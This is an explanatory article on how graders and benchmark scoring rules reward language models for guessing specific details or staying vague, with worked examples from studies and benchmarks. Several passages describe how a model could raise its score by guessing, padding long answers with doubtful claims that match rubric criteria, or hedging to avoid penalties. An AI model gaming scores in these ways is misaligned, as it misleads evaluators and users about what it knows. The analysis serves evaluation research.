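Anthropic addresses vagueness more directly in the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026. It asks Claude to be calibrated and open about its confidence, and generally to avoid being deliberately vague. It also lists needless caveats as a fault of over-cautious models. Unlike the replies that annoy Horn, an answer such as "1879" from a model that is unsure of the day would fit these instructions well, because it leaves out detail the model doesn't know.

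Both companies therefore want their models' hedging to match real uncertainty. If the models add caveats to plainly true claims, the written rules don't directly cause this, although a model could learn the habit by applying the instruction to "express uncertainty" too widely.

### Whether training on human preferences explains both habits

Developers commonly train assistants on human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, a separate model learns to predict their choices, and the developer adjusts the assistant so that its answers score higher with that model. This training could encourage assistants both to guess details and to stay vague. Raters may favour the most exact-sounding answer when they can't check a date, and they may favour a long answer that covers every option and looks balanced.

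For short answers, training on human preferences might strengthen a model's tendency to guess, but it doesn't create it. The Pythia models were trained only on the Pile, without human comparisons, and the larger ones still favoured wrong specific endings. Kalai and colleagues' proof also applies to models that have only been pretrained. Hallucination rates range from 4% to 59%, which suggests that later training can greatly reduce guessing when a developer aims for that.

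The explanation for long answers is plausible but largely untested. Horn offers several guesses about the cause of needless caveats, including rewards during reinforcement learning and attempts to avoid flattery, but has no evidence to choose between them. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) does show that style can vary while the facts stay the same. In its example, several models correctly explain what HTTP stands for, but one is wordier, and the version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT uses more bold text and emojis than the version for developers. A person choosing between the answers might notice these differences, which a test of factual accuracy would miss.

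Scoring rules could explain both habits even if human taste played no part. A model might give each of four precursors a 25% chance of being the right one for a film. On a short test with one correct answer, naming any one of them scores 0.25 points on average, and "it depends" scores nothing. If a grader checks a long answer against a list of key points, naming all four is certain to include the right one, and the grader may not deduct points for the other three. A model trained to maximise its score would guess on the short test and list all four in the long answer.

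Whether adding more items to an answer raises its score depends on how the benchmark treats wrong items. On a legal benchmark described by Artificial Analysis, a single serious made-up fact cancels all credit for a piece of work, so padding an answer with doubtful options would be a bad strategy. On health conversations graded against physicians' criteria, Artificial Analysis adjusts scores for length, which makes it harder for a model to raise its score by mentioning more.

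It's also possible that models pick up both habits from their training text. A biographical sentence nearly always names a town, while a review article about ALD gives ranges because it covers many reactors and precursors. On this view, GPT-4o gave a range for zinc oxide because experts do the same when they write about it in general.

A developer could test these explanations by giving one model the same questions before and after preference training, asking for both short and long answers. The ranges and caveats should be much rarer before that training if human preferences cause them, but already present if the model copied them from review articles.

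## What expert graders reward

Whether a model gains by guessing details or by staying vague depends partly on who grades its answers. Experts in several studies complained about missing detail, and some treated it as an inaccuracy. The effect of detail alone on accuracy ratings is harder to isolate, because the specific and generic answers in these studies usually also differed in how true they were.

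### From a claim to a score

Suppose a film's published growth per cycle is 1.2 Å and a model answers "1.5 Å". An expert who remembers the published figure will notice the mistake, while one who doesn't can look it up or let the claim pass. If the model answers "usually between 0.5 and 2 Å", the range agrees with nearly any figure the expert half remembers, so the expert has little reason to check it. Broad claims are less likely to be false, and graders are also less likely to catch the false ones.

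Experts can give a broad claim a lower accuracy score because it is vague. The ALDbench team suspected that their own graders had done this.

The wording of the grading question matters too. In *ExpertQA*, Malaviya, Lee and colleagues (2023) asked 484 experts in 32 fields to write questions and then judge the answers, most of which came from systems built on GPT-4. The experts judged whether "every word" of each sentence was factually correct, a wording that favours broad claims. Vagueness showed up on a separate scale for usefulness. In answers the experts had marked as not useful, the team found that the systems often hedged or gave generic information on obscure topics.

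The experts rated just over half of the sentences "definitely correct". They could also choose "probably correct" or "unsure", and Malaviya and colleagues suggest that facts are hard to judge confidently in a short time.

Experts skip some checks. For *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues watched ten scientists and engineers assess answers about their own papers. Only one set out to check whether the references in the answers were real. Several more found made-up citation details once the researchers gave them a checklist.

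How thoroughly graders check can decide which answer gets the better score. Imagine that a specific claim has a 30% chance of being false and a generic one 5%. A grader who notices a false claim takes off 3 points, and half of all graders take off 1 point for vagueness. If graders notice half of the false claims, the average losses are

specific: 0.30 × 0.5 × 3 = 0.45 points

generic: 0.05 × 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1 ≈ 0.58 points.

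If graders notice every false claim, the loss becomes 0.90 for the specific claim and 0.65 for the generic one. The numbers are invented, but they show how hurried graders could favour the specific claim and careful graders the generic one, even though both groups dislike vagueness equally.

### When missing detail counts as an error

The experts in the study by Martin-Boyle's team worked at or with NASA's Langley Research Center. Each chose three of their own papers, wrote twelve questions about them and gave their reactions aloud as they first read the answers. The answers came from a system that searched the papers for relevant passages and passed them to Mixtral 8x7B, an open model far weaker than current ones.

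In the first half of each session, the experts had no list of errors to look for. These are some of the faults they raised unprompted:

| Fault | Experts who raised it (out of 10) |
|---|---|
| Misinterpreted the paper | 10 |
| Right general idea, wrong details | 8 |
| Right general idea, missing details | 8 |
| Missed the main point | 8 |
| Too wordy | 8 |
| Made-up numbers | 1 |
| Made-up citation details | 1 |

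The table counts experts rather than answers, so an expert who complained about missing details once counts the same as one who complained about all twelve answers. It shows that nearly every expert cared about missing detail, but it doesn't show how heavily they would have penalised it.

Martin-Boyle and colleagues classify some answers as "correct but incomplete", but it is hard to separate incomplete answers from incorrect ones consistently. In an earlier round, for which experts on the research team wrote the questions, one question asked how engineers had tested some microphones before using them. The system correctly named all four kinds of measurement but left out details such as the frequency and sound pressure used for calibration. The experts said that a description of the microphones' performance would be inaccurate without these details, with good reason, since the results depend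 on those settings. Yet when an answer in a similar case left out the main test of the microphone array, an expert called it "accurate but incomplete". These two reactions could easily lead to different scores on a single accuracy scale.

In *Physician Perspectives on ChatGPT-4o as a Patient Resource for Abdominal Cancer Surgeries*, one of the inaccuracies a surgeon pointed out was similarly an omission. An answer about recovery from liver surgery didn't mention major hepatectomy, the removal of a large part of the liver. The surgeons were instructed to judge comprehensiveness under "quality", but that answer's median score was 4 for quality and only 3 for accuracy. The surgeons didn't explain each rating, so other faults may have contributed to the lower accuracy score.

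Experts may also be dissatisfied with a detailed answer if it doesn't address their question or includes material they didn't ask for. One of the NASA experts asked how manufacturers make diffractive optics, which are components that bend light with fine surface patterns, and got a description of their properties and uses. The expert said "None of it's wrong", but it didn't answer the question. Another expert asked for the main technical proposition of a paper and objected that the answer also included its justification and impact.

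Experts also disagree about how much detail is enough. Some graders wanted full technical detail, while others found it wordy and preferred a summary. An average rating can hide this disagreement, since a middling score could mean that everyone was mildly satisfied or that half the graders wanted more detail and half wanted less.

Goren and colleagues note that in some earlier evaluations, of both chatbots and factual answers, graders had instructions to favour more specific answers. These ratings can't show what graders would have preferred without the instructions.

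### A narrow miss can beat a broad hit

People who receive estimates will accept some error in exchange for detail. In *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty*, Yaniv and Foster (1995) ran three studies in which participants ranked estimates by preference. In one example, retold in their *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation* (1997), participants compared two estimates of how many countries belonged to the United Nations in 1987, "140–150" and "50–300". They knew the correct answer was 159, but 90% preferred "140–150", even though only "50–300" contains it.

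The midpoints of the two ranges, 145 and 175, miss the true value by 14 and 16. These errors are nearly equal, so the estimates differ mainly in width.

To explain such choices, Yaniv and Foster measure an estimate's error relative to the precision it claims:

normalised error = |t − m| ÷ g,

where *t* is the true value, *m* is the midpoint of the range and *g* is its width. The narrow range has a normalised error of 14 ÷ 10 = 1.4 and the broad one 16 ÷ 250 ≈ 0.06, so on error alone the broad range wins easily. In their model, readers add a second penalty that grows with the width of the range. Using a logarithm for that penalty gives a simple version:

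total penalty = |t − m| ÷ g + α × ln g.

Here α is how much the reader cares about detail. The narrow range gets a penalty of about 1.4 + 2.3α and the broad one about 0.06 + 5.5α, so the narrow range is better for readers with α above roughly 0.42.

Under this version of the formula, a reader with an α above 0.5 will prefer a range that is too narrow to contain the truth. For a given error in the midpoint, the penalty is lowest when the width equals the error divided by α, but a range contains the truth only if it is at least twice as wide as that error. If the true value is 159, the midpoint is 145 and α is 1, the range with the lowest penalty is 138–152, which excludes 159.

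People who give estimates seem to behave accordingly. Yaniv and Foster asked 43 students for ranges that they were 95% sure contained the answers to general-knowledge questions. Only 43% of the ranges contained the answer. The median student would have had to make the ranges 17 times as wide to reach 95%.

The preference for detail has limits, because the formula also penalises false precision. The ranges "120–140" and "130–132" miss the true number of UN members by about the same amount, but the normalised error is about 1.5 for the first and 14 for the second. By the same reasoning, if a film grows by 1.2 Å per cycle, an answer of "1.53 Å" could look worse than "roughly 1.5 Å".

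Yaniv and Foster point out that a listener can see straight away how informative an estimate is but learns only later how accurate it was. A grader who scores an answer without checking it knows only how informative the answer is.

These experiments apply only partly to AI graders. The participants chose which estimate was better rather than which was more accurate, so their choices are closer to ratings of overall quality than to accuracy ratings. A nearly right answer is also less useful for some kinds of fact. The estimate "140–150" is nearly right, but an answer that names the wrong precursor for a film may be useless even if the two chemicals have similar names.

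### Confident wording

A specific answer often sounds confident, and confidence can affect ratings independently of specificity. The best-known test used crowdworkers and models that are now old. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, told models to answer either cautiously or authoritatively and hid the instruction from the crowdworkers. One group marked errors, another rated overall quality and a third rated how assertive each answer sounded. The researchers also checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves to estimate the true error rates.

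The crowdworkers missed many factual errors, and they missed more in assertive answers. They also thought cautious answers contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, while the researchers found fewer. The cautious answers tended to be shorter and make fewer claims, so there was less to get wrong. Assertiveness had a correlation of 0.68 with overall quality ratings.

However, the instructions changed the answers' level of detail as well as their tone. When asked how to make sloe gin, one model in cautious mode said it didn't know much about the subject and described ordinary gin in general terms. In authoritative mode, it gave a recipe with quantities. Detail could therefore explain some of the apparent effect of confidence. The researchers' error counts are also imperfect, because the researchers knew what they were testing for and weren't specialists in every topic.

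Two newer experiments separate confidence from content more cleanly. In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), people rated medical, gardening and mathematical responses labeled as high or low confidence. They perceived responses labeled high confidence as slightly more accurate (3.77 against 3.62). The gap between correct and incorrect responses was the same size. But correctness explained about 46% of the remaining variation in trust, and the confidence label only about 0.4%.

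*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) compares how often people accepted an AI system's statements with and without a hedge. Adding hedges to wrong statements lowered acceptance from 59% to 34%, but when the system mistakenly hedged correct statements, acceptance also fell, from 87% to 49%. The 49% figure comes from only 13 mistaken hedges, so the true drop could be much smaller or larger.

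If experts react the same way, a model that hedges a true answer could receive a lower accuracy rating. But both experiments varied the signs of confidence and kept the level of detail the same. Someone who distrusts "probably 14 March 1879" might still accept "1879".

### Scores that move together

Graders often give similar scores on criteria that are meant to be separate. One possible reason is the halo effect, in which a grader's overall impression of an answer influences each score. An expert who dislikes an answer because it is vague might lower its accuracy score without finding a false statement.

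Hosking and colleagues had crowdworkers rate some responses paired with the wrong request. Relevance scores fell, as expected, but the workers also reported more factual errors in these responses, even though they were told to judge facts regardless of the request. The researchers suspect that workers formed a bad first impression and then expected to find errors.

Another possible explanation is that some workers judged the facts against the wrong product. Some of the requests asked for product descriptions, and a true statement about a kettle looks false if it is read as describing a lamp.

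*Plausibility as Failure* (2025) describes halo-like grading more directly. Its evaluators tended to treat an answer's density and number of references as signs of quality, whether or not the references were credible. They also "compressed complex instruments into simpler impressions" and sometimes rewarded fluency, length and apparent completeness, which can help errors go unnoticed.

Ratings of answers about abdominal cancer surgery are consistent with this. Seven surgeons rated 28 answers from GPT-4o on each criterion from 1 ("poor") to 5 ("excellent"). The averages were 3.54 for quality, 3.57 for accuracy and 3.62 for "tangibility" (how far an answer gives guidance a patient can act on). On 26 of the 28 questions, the median scores for accuracy and tangibility were identical.

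This agreement could come from a halo effect or from the answers themselves. If a patient asks what to do about a wound that has started to open, advice to contact the surgeon is both accurate and easy to act on. Medians from seven raters on a five-point scale also coincide easily. The surgeons didn't rate specificity, so we can't tell from their scores whether they rated vague answers as less accurate.

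Thirteen specialists did rate specificity in a study of answers about breast cancer. Liu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models as a Consulting Hotline for Patients With Breast Cancer*, put 15 questions from patients and 15 based on clinical guidelines to GPT-4, in English and Chinese, and to Baidu's ERNIE Bot 4.0 in Chinese. They used a different scale for each criterion:

| Criterion | Scale | Median | Meaning of the median | Ratings with the top score |
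|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 1–6 | 5 | Nearly all correct | 9% |
| Practicality | 1–4 | 3 | Moderately practical | 17% |
| Specificity | 1–5 | 3 | General, with some specific details | 4% |

The specialists rated the answers about as highly for practicality as for accuracy. Both medians are one step below the top of their scales, and a larger share of ratings reached the top for practicality than for accuracy. They rated specificity lower, with a median two steps below the top. The specialists evidently could rate an answer nearly all correct and still find it rather general, so any halo effect was far from complete.

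The models did worse on the questions written for specialists than on the patient questions. The share of accuracy ratings that were 5 or 6 fell from 80% to 71%, and the share of top ratings fell from 26% to 9% for practicality and from 5.6% to 2.4% for specificity. The differences were significant on all three criteria (p < 0.001), although the test treated the 13 ratings of each answer as independent.

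The breast cancer team blame generic answers for the lower accuracy and practicality. For example, the models said that patients need regular follow-up and examinations but gave no specifics. The explanation is plausible, but the team didn't report whether the most generic answers also had the lowest accuracy ratings. The specialist questions may also have been harder, and not all of them were narrow (one was "What are the screening methods for breast cancer?").

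The team also call the share of accuracy ratings of 4 or below the "hallucination rate". A 4 means "More correct than incorrect", and nobody recorded whether a low rating was due to an invented fact. If generic answers lowered the accuracy ratings, as the team believe, some of these "hallucinations" were only vague statements.

### Experts and lay readers

Experts should be harder to fool with a false detail. One of the NASA scientists asked what a diffractive optic is, and the system replied that it changes light through processes such as reflection, refraction and absorption. This would probably sound knowledgeable to a lay reader, but the scientist objected that such a component works by diffraction, as its name suggests, not by those processes.

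People without expert knowledge notice missing detail more easily than false detail. In the earlier round of the NASA study, a language-model developer reviewed the same 68 answers as the experts who had written the questions. One answer left out the main test of a microphone array, and both the developer and the expert noted that it lacked detail. Only the expert noticed that it also muddled the order of the tests. Readers who can't check the facts may therefore penalise a generic answer but miss false details.

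Lay readers do reward truth when checking is easy. Kamoda, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Influence of Evaluation Aspects on Long-Form Response Assessment*, had crowdworkers rate 1,200 answers to questions from a Reddit forum and gave them ten relevant web pages for each question. The team then fitted a formula that predicts how far an answer falls below the top acceptability score of 3:

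shortfall = 2.05 × (share of factuality points lost) + 0.74 × (wrong amount of information) + 0.34 × (wrong level of formality).

Factuality has by far the largest weight, but the full weight applies only in the extreme case of a completely inaccurate answer. Losing one of the three factuality points lowers acceptability by about 0.68 points, slightly less than the 0.74 for giving too little information. These readers therefore penalized an accurate answer that said too little about as much as one with enough information but a modest factual error.

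Hosking's crowdworkers gave factual errors much less weight in their overall ratings than Kamoda's workers did, and penalised refusals to answer most. They didn't have the search results that Kamoda's workers saw. A different group of workers also marked the errors in Hosking's study, whereas Kamoda's workers scored factuality and acceptability together, so a halo effect could have made factuality look more important in Kamoda's study than it was.

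Experts and lay readers also need different amounts of detail. The breast cancer team argue that generic answers have little value for specialists but may help patients, who need an overview before they talk to a doctor. A specialist who grades an answer meant for patients could therefore mark it down for leaving out details few patients would use.

### When the less specific answer wins

Making an answer less specific can improve it if the lost details were wrong. Goren and colleagues compared 100 original answers with versions in which a model had replaced the claims it was unsure of with broader ones. Each pair went to GPT-5.6 Sol three times, without any sign of which version was which. The judging model had to choose the answer that would be more useful to the person asking, considering both correctness and relevant information, and could consult two web sources. The majority verdict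 depended heavily on which model had written the answers:

| Model that wrote the answers | Less specific version won | Tie | Original won |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 18 | 2 | 0 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 15 | 4 | 1 |
| Qwen3-30B | 12 | 3 | 5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 10 | 7 | 3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3 | 5 | 12 |
| All | 58 | 21 | 21 |

With GPT-5.2, the less specific version usually lost, by 12 to 3. In many of those pairs, the judging model rated both versions about equally correct, or found the same error in both, and preferred the original for its extra detail, clearer organisation or fuller coverage. The less specific version won when it removed an important error and kept the core of the answer. There were only 20 pairs, but a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 3.5% of the time.

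One person also judged 30 of the pairs and agreed with the majority verdict on 25. This is reasonable support for using a language model as the judge, but a specialist may have different preferences from this person.

Making an answer less specific can remove nearly everything useful from it. In another of Goren's examples, a user asks why a friend hasn't replied after an argument. The original answer suggests that the friend might be upset, overwhelmed or busy, while a less specific version says that the friend "may be experiencing an emotion".

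None of these studies measures the causal effect of specificity on accuracy ratings. In the preference test, the model gave up uncertain details, which changed both the truth of its answers and their specificity, so the test can't show how much graders reward detail for its own sake. Yaniv and Foster's study has a similar problem because the narrower range was also the false one. The expert studies are weaker evidence still, because nobody deliberately varied the answers' level of detail. The experiment on hedged statements kept the truth the same, but it varied expressed doubt rather than specificity.

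The closest evidence comes from the pairs in which GPT-5.2's two versions were equally correct, where the judging model favoured the more detailed version. But it was judging usefulness, and an expert asked only about accuracy might have rated those pairs as ties. If the pattern holds for other strong models, broader wording will help less as models become more accurate, because it will have fewer errors to remove.

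## How the scoring rule decides whether vagueness pays

Experts who find an answer true but too vague must decide for themselves how much credit to give it. Most automated benchmarks set the credit in advance with a scoring rule. A model with partial knowledge may get its best score from a vague answer under one rule and no credit for the same answer under another.

### One birthday, four scores

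Suppose a model is 60% sure that Einstein was born on 14 March 1879 and 98% sure that he was born in 1879. These are the average scores it can expect for giving the full date or only the year:

| Scoring rule | Full date | Year only |
|---|---|---|
| Any true answer scores 1 | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| Only the full date scores 1 | 0.60 | 0 |
| True answers score their informativeness, errors score 0 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
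| True answers score their informativeness, errors score −1 | 0.20 | 0.51 |

Answering with only the year scores higher when any true answer earns full marks, and also when detail earns credit but errors are heavily penalized. Answering with the full date scores higher when only an exact match counts, and slightly higher when detail earns credit and errors carry no penalty.

The rule with errors at −1 comes from Ellinger and Groh, who call the score utility:

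- no answer scores 0
- a correct answer scores its informativeness, from 0 to 1
- a wrong answer scores −1

Informativeness is a logarithmic score for dates within a 1,000-year window, where the full date scores 1 and the year alone scores log 1,000 ÷ log 365,000 ≈ 0.54. A wrong answer loses 1 point. With a 98% chance of being right, the year has an expected utility of 0.98 × 0.54 − 0.02 × 1 ≈ 0.51. With a 60% chance, the full date has an expected utility of 0.60 × 1 − 0.40 × 1 = 0.20.

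Ellinger and Groh score places in the same way, starting from the 1,092 cities in their data. Naming a country typically leaves 32 of those cities possible, so it scores log(1,092 ÷ 32) ÷ log 1,092 ≈ 0.50, about half as much as naming the city (for example, "Germany" instead of "Ulm").

### What an error should cost

The size of the penalty determines how sure a model should be before it gives the day. If a wrong answer costs λ points and the year is 98% likely to be right, the full date has the higher expected score when its own probability is above

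0.98 × (0.54 + λ) ÷ (1 + λ).

This threshold is 53% with no penalty for errors, 75% with a 1-point penalty, and 87% with a 3-point penalty, which Kalai and colleagues propose for a 75% confidence target. As the penalty grows, the threshold approaches 98%, so the extra detail is worth giving only if it adds almost no risk of error.

The penalty for errors can also determine which model scores higher. Ellinger and Groh trained a version of Ministral 3 3B to give broader answers, or none, when it was unsure. On places of birth and death, the original model scored 0.44 and the trained version 0.11 when errors carried no penalty. When each error counted as −1, the scores were −0.12 for the original and 0.05 for the trained version. The trained version would probably suit someone who has to act on the answers, though someone who will check every answer anyway might prefer the original.

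A fixed penalty has the odd effect that a vaguer answer needs a higher chance of being right to be worth giving. A correct century earns only 0.18 points and a wrong one loses a full point, so a model should name a century only if it has at least an 85% chance of being right. The threshold is 65% for a year and 50% for a full date. The penalty is also the same however close a wrong answer is, so "10 March 1879" loses as much as "10 March 1579".

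If the scoring rule gives no credit for detail, though, a model can raise its accuracy just by being vague. When Ellinger and Groh replaced the dates given by their smallest model, LFM2.5-1.2B, with just the century, accuracy rose from 14% to 87%. Utility rose from −0.74 to 0.03, barely better than never answering.

### When "an author" beats a real answer

Ellinger and Groh also compared answers in pairs, using a rule that puts correctness before detail. A correct answer beats an abstention, and an abstention beats a wrong answer. If both answers are correct, the more detailed one wins.

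To find out how much this rule favours saying very little, they compared the models' answers with empty ones, which they always counted as correct. For a question about who wrote a book, the empty answer was "an author", and for one about someone's spouse it was "someone".

The empty answers won more often than they lost against all four models, both before and after training. The trained version of Qwen3.5-9B came closest to beating them, winning 33% of the comparisons and losing 48%. The best of the untrained models, Gemma 4 31B, won 25% and lost 75%.

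Under this rule, a specific answer has to be right more than half the time to beat an empty answer that is always right. On these questions, the models were right between 7% and 53% of the time. The trained Qwen model reached 53%, but many of its correct answers were no more detailed than "an author", so they only tied with the empty answer. Always answering "I don't know" also won more often than it lost in six of the eight comparisons.

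The rule doesn't always favour vague answers. In the Einstein example, the full date beats the year when the full date is right (60% of the time) and loses when only the year is right (38%). The rule's weakness is that it ignores how much more specific one answer is than the other. A correct full date counts as one win whether it is compared with "in the past" or "March 1879". Under the utility function, by contrast, an answer that leaves the whole 1,000 years open scores 0.

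### Counting true claims

Long answers need a different scoring rule because they contain many claims. In 2023, Sewon Min and colleagues introduced FActScore, an early and influential measure for such answers. Software splits an answer into atomic claims, short statements that each contain one piece of information, and checks them against a source such as Wikipedia. The score is the share of claims that the source supports.

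Scoring an answer by the share of its claims that are true is close to giving full marks for any true answer, so a model can do well by being vague. A biography with ten specific claims, eight of them true, scores 80%. Deleting the two false claims or replacing them with broader true ones raises the score to 100%. Adding ten empty claims instead, such as "Einstein was a person", raises it to 90% without correcting either error.

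Shomee, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *SCORE* that measures of factual support don't check whether the critical details are present and correct.

One remedy is to add recall, which measures how much of the desired information an answer contains. Jerry Wei and colleagues at Google DeepMind did this in *Long-form factuality in large language models* (2024). They chose a number of true claims, *K*, that a reader would want, and combined the share of claims that are true with the number of true claims as a fraction of *K*. For an answer with no more than *K* true claims, their score simplifies to

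2 × true claims ÷ (all claims + *K*).

A model can no longer get a high score by making only a few safe claims. If *K* is 10, an answer with three claims, all true, scores 6 ÷ 13 ≈ 0.46, while an answer with ten claims, eight of them true, scores 16 ÷ 20 = 0.80.

Ten broad claims that are all true score 1, because each counts as much as a specific one. This kind of recall discourages short answers but not vague ones. It also rewards some guessing, because adding a claim raises the expected score if its chance of being true is more than half the current score. For example, an answer that scores 0.80 benefits from any extra claim with more than a 40% chance of being true.

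Measuring recall against a list of required facts makes padding less useful, since "Einstein was a person" is unlikely to be on the list. But someone still has to decide whether "born in the nineteenth century" counts as giving Einstein's date of birth.

### Tests with one reference answer

Short factual tests usually have one reference answer for each question. Yona, Aharoni and Geva noted that such tests mark correct but less specific answers as wrong, and so underestimate what models know. They instead gave each question a list of acceptable answers. Ellinger and Groh report that the list for who wrote *The Golden Gate* runs from "Alistair MacLean" through "a Scottish novelist" to "a novelist".

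Credit falls exponentially with each step down this list. Wrong answers score the same as abstentions, so there is no penalty for guessing. If each step halved the credit, answering "MacLean" would have a higher expected score than answering "a Scottish novelist" whenever the model gave the first answer more than half the probability it gave the second.

*SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025), the current version of SimpleQA, cuts OpenAI's 4,326 questions to 1,000. It keeps a single reference answer per question but corrects reference dates that were more or less precise than the question required.

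For questions with numerical answers, they added an explicit range of accepted answers. The reference for the longitude of Lilongwe, the capital of Malawi, is 33.7738, but anything between 33.7586 and 33.8022 counts as correct, so a model can answer "33.8" and get full credit. Adding these ranges raised the score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from 56.5% to 58.4% on the same questions.

Generic answers are still hard to grade. Haas and colleagues had a model grade each response ten times, then read the responses whose grades varied most. One was a reply to a question about how many years a character in the television series *Severance* had worked in his department. The reference answer is 7. The reply said he had worked there for a very long time and that the series doesn't give a precise number. The model sometimes graded this as an attempt to answer and sometimes didn't.

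SimpleQA Verified keeps the original three grades: correct, incorrect and not attempted. The main score combines the share of all questions that a model gets right with the share of attempted questions that it gets right, and works out as

2 × correct answers ÷ (all questions + attempted questions).

If the grader treats a true but coarse answer as "not attempted", as the original SimpleQA rules do with "1879" for a full date, the answer scores the same as "I don't know". As with the score for long answers, a specific guess raises the expected score if its chance of being right is more than half the current score. Gemini 2.5 Pro led the test in September 2025 with 55.6%, so it would gain from any guess with more than a 28% chance of being right.

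### The same answer under different instructions

Researchers who use these tests often rewrite the grading instructions, which can change how vague answers are graded. *Cortex* (2026) includes a shortened SimpleQA prompt that counts "incomplete" answers as incorrect and answers "too vague to make a factual claim" as not attempted. A grader who followed this prompt literally could mark "1879" as incorrect and "a long time ago" as not attempted, giving the more informative answer the worse grade.

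*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) counts an answer as correct if it "matches, implies or covers" the reference, and any other attempt as incorrect. If the reference is 14 March 1879, the answer "1879" doesn't imply it, but a grader could reasonably think the year covers the full date.

Benchmarks also grade hedged answers differently. *SealQA* (2025) counts a correct answer as correct even if the model adds that it isn't sure and would have to double-check. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind Artificial Analysis's factual test, gives a stricter example. A model asked who proposed a famous thought experiment replies that it doesn't know, but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. The answer is Ginet, but the reply is graded "not attempted". A model that opens with "I don't know" can therefore name several candidates without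 risking a penalty, but it can't gain credit for them.

Other teams have tightened the rules on evasive answers. *KoSimpleQA* (2025), a Korean test, found that the original grading classed too many answers as "not attempted". It now marks a reply as incorrect if the reply gives a name when the question asks for a date, or invents a reason for not knowing, such as a lack of clear records. *Consolidating RLVR Capabilities Across Domains* (2026) adds a rule against denying that the person or event in the question exists when the reference names one. Both changes penalize models for presenting ignorance as a fact about the world.

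### A partial grade that earns nothing

AA-Omniscience has a separate grade for partial answers, which seems meant to reward correct but coarse ones. Jackson and colleagues define a partial answer as accurate and nearly complete but "not at the correct level of detail". Their example is a question about the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. The reference answer is 24.8, so "25" is partial and "28.0" is incorrect.

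But the main score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so a partial answer adds nothing. In the Einstein example, the full date would score 0.20 on average. The year, if graded as partial, would score 0 when right and −1 when wrong, for an average of −0.02. The model would do better to say "I don't know", which scores 0.

The year might not even count as partial. In one grading example, the reference answer is version 1.5.0 of a piece of software, and "1.5" is incorrect because it is incomplete. That answer loses a point, but "25" for 24.8 is not penalized, even though it is also less detailed than the reference.

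The instructions are no clearer about extra detail. If the reference answer for a company's earnings is "100 million", then "100.2 million" is correct. But if the reference answer for a profit is 28 million, "28.1 million" is only partially correct, because it has more detail than the reference. Most questions specify the format of the answer, which should make such cases less common, but these examples don't show whether an extra digit will help a model's rating.

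The penalty for errors matters more than these details. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model refusing every question would score 0, which would have placed it fourth among the 36 models they tested in 2025. They suggest that a future version could deduct half a point per error instead of a full point. Guessing would then be worthwhile when the chance of being right was above 33%, instead of 50%.

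Taking only half a point off per error could reorder today's leading models. In November 2026, according to Artificial Analysis, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%, but Gemini 4 Carbon led on the main score, 54 to 46. These figures imply that Fable 5.1 answered about 22% of the questions wrongly, compared with about 5% for Carbon. With the smaller penalty, Fable 5.1 would score about 57 and Carbon about 56.

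### Scoring specificity separately

A separate score for specificity should let an evaluator reward detail without confusing it with accuracy. Shomee and colleagues designed such a score for answers about natural hazards. Their 1,412 questions are written as if professionals were asking them, such as a transportation planner preparing for hurricanes in Miami.

They have a language model split each answer into atomic claims and look for four details: the type of hazard, the location, the timeline and the intensity. Three evaluator models then label each detail "yes" if the retrieved research papers support it, "no" if they don't and "n/a" if the claim doesn't mention it. The majority label counts. The final score is a weighted average of the share of "yes" labels for each detail:

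specificity = 0.6 × hazard + 0.2 × location + 0.1 × timeline + 0.1 × intensity.

If an answer doesn't mention a detail, the team leaves that detail out of the score and divides by the remaining weights. They did this so that rarely mentioned details, such as intensity, wouldn't lower every score. But it means that an answer isn't penalized for omitting a detail.

A less specific answer can get a higher specificity score. An answer that mentions only the hazard, and always has support for it, scores 0.6 ÷ 0.6 = 1. An answer that mentions all four details, with full support for the hazard and location but support for only half of its timelines and intensities, scores 0.6 + 0.2 + 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.90.

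The measure is therefore better at catching unsupported details than missing ones. Many of the questions also name the hazard and the location, which together have 80% of the weight, so a model can earn much of the score by repeating words from the question. Scoring a missing detail as 0 whenever the question calls for that detail would fix part of the problem.

People don't always agree on whether an answer contains a detail. Pairs of human annotators gave the same label for the hazard 92% of the time but for the timeline only 52%. One answer predicted impacts over the "next 30–50 years", a range that didn't appear in the papers. The human annotators labelled it "yes" because it gave a timeline, GPT-4o labelled it "n/a" because it was vague, and the smaller model Qwen3-8B labelled it "no" because it had no support. The same phrase could raise the timeline score, lower it or leave it unchanged.

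Shomee and colleagues also use a test that may better reveal generic answers, in which they change the hazard or location in a question and measure how much the answer changes. Answers from Gemini 2.5 changed less than those from GPT-4o, which the team takes as a sign that Gemini's were more generic. This makes sense, since advice that stays the same for Miami and San Diego can't depend much on either city. A model could still do well on the test by inventing different details for each place, so the answers also need to be checked for truth.

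### Physicians' checklists

HealthBench, a test from OpenAI, has 5,000 health conversations, each with its own rubric written by physicians. A language model checks the next reply against each criterion separately. As Artificial Analysis describes the scoring, a reply gains points for meeting desirable criteria and loses points for meeting undesirable ones. The result is then

points earned ÷ total points available for desirable criteria.

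Physicians who write a rubric decide how much detail a good reply needs, one criterion at a time. A generic sentence can meet the criterion "recommends follow-up", but a reply must give a number to meet a criterion that requires the maximum daily dose of paracetamol. Two physicians' rubrics for the same conversation could therefore reward very different replies, even though both physicians want accurate advice.

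A rubric can't cover every possible mistake. An invented dose lowers the score if it breaks a criterion about doses, but a false statement that no criterion covers has no effect. A model could therefore gain points by adding doubtful details if some of them match criteria.

The main score also drops by 2.99 percentage points for each 500 characters above 2,000, or by 1.47 on HealthBench Professional, a set of 525 conversations with clinicians. Suppose the desirable criteria in a HealthBench rubric add up to 20 points. If an extra 500 characters meet one more criterion worth one point, the reply gains 5 percentage points and loses about 3. A wide-ranging reply can therefore still score higher by adding material, as long as enough of it meets the rubric's criteria.

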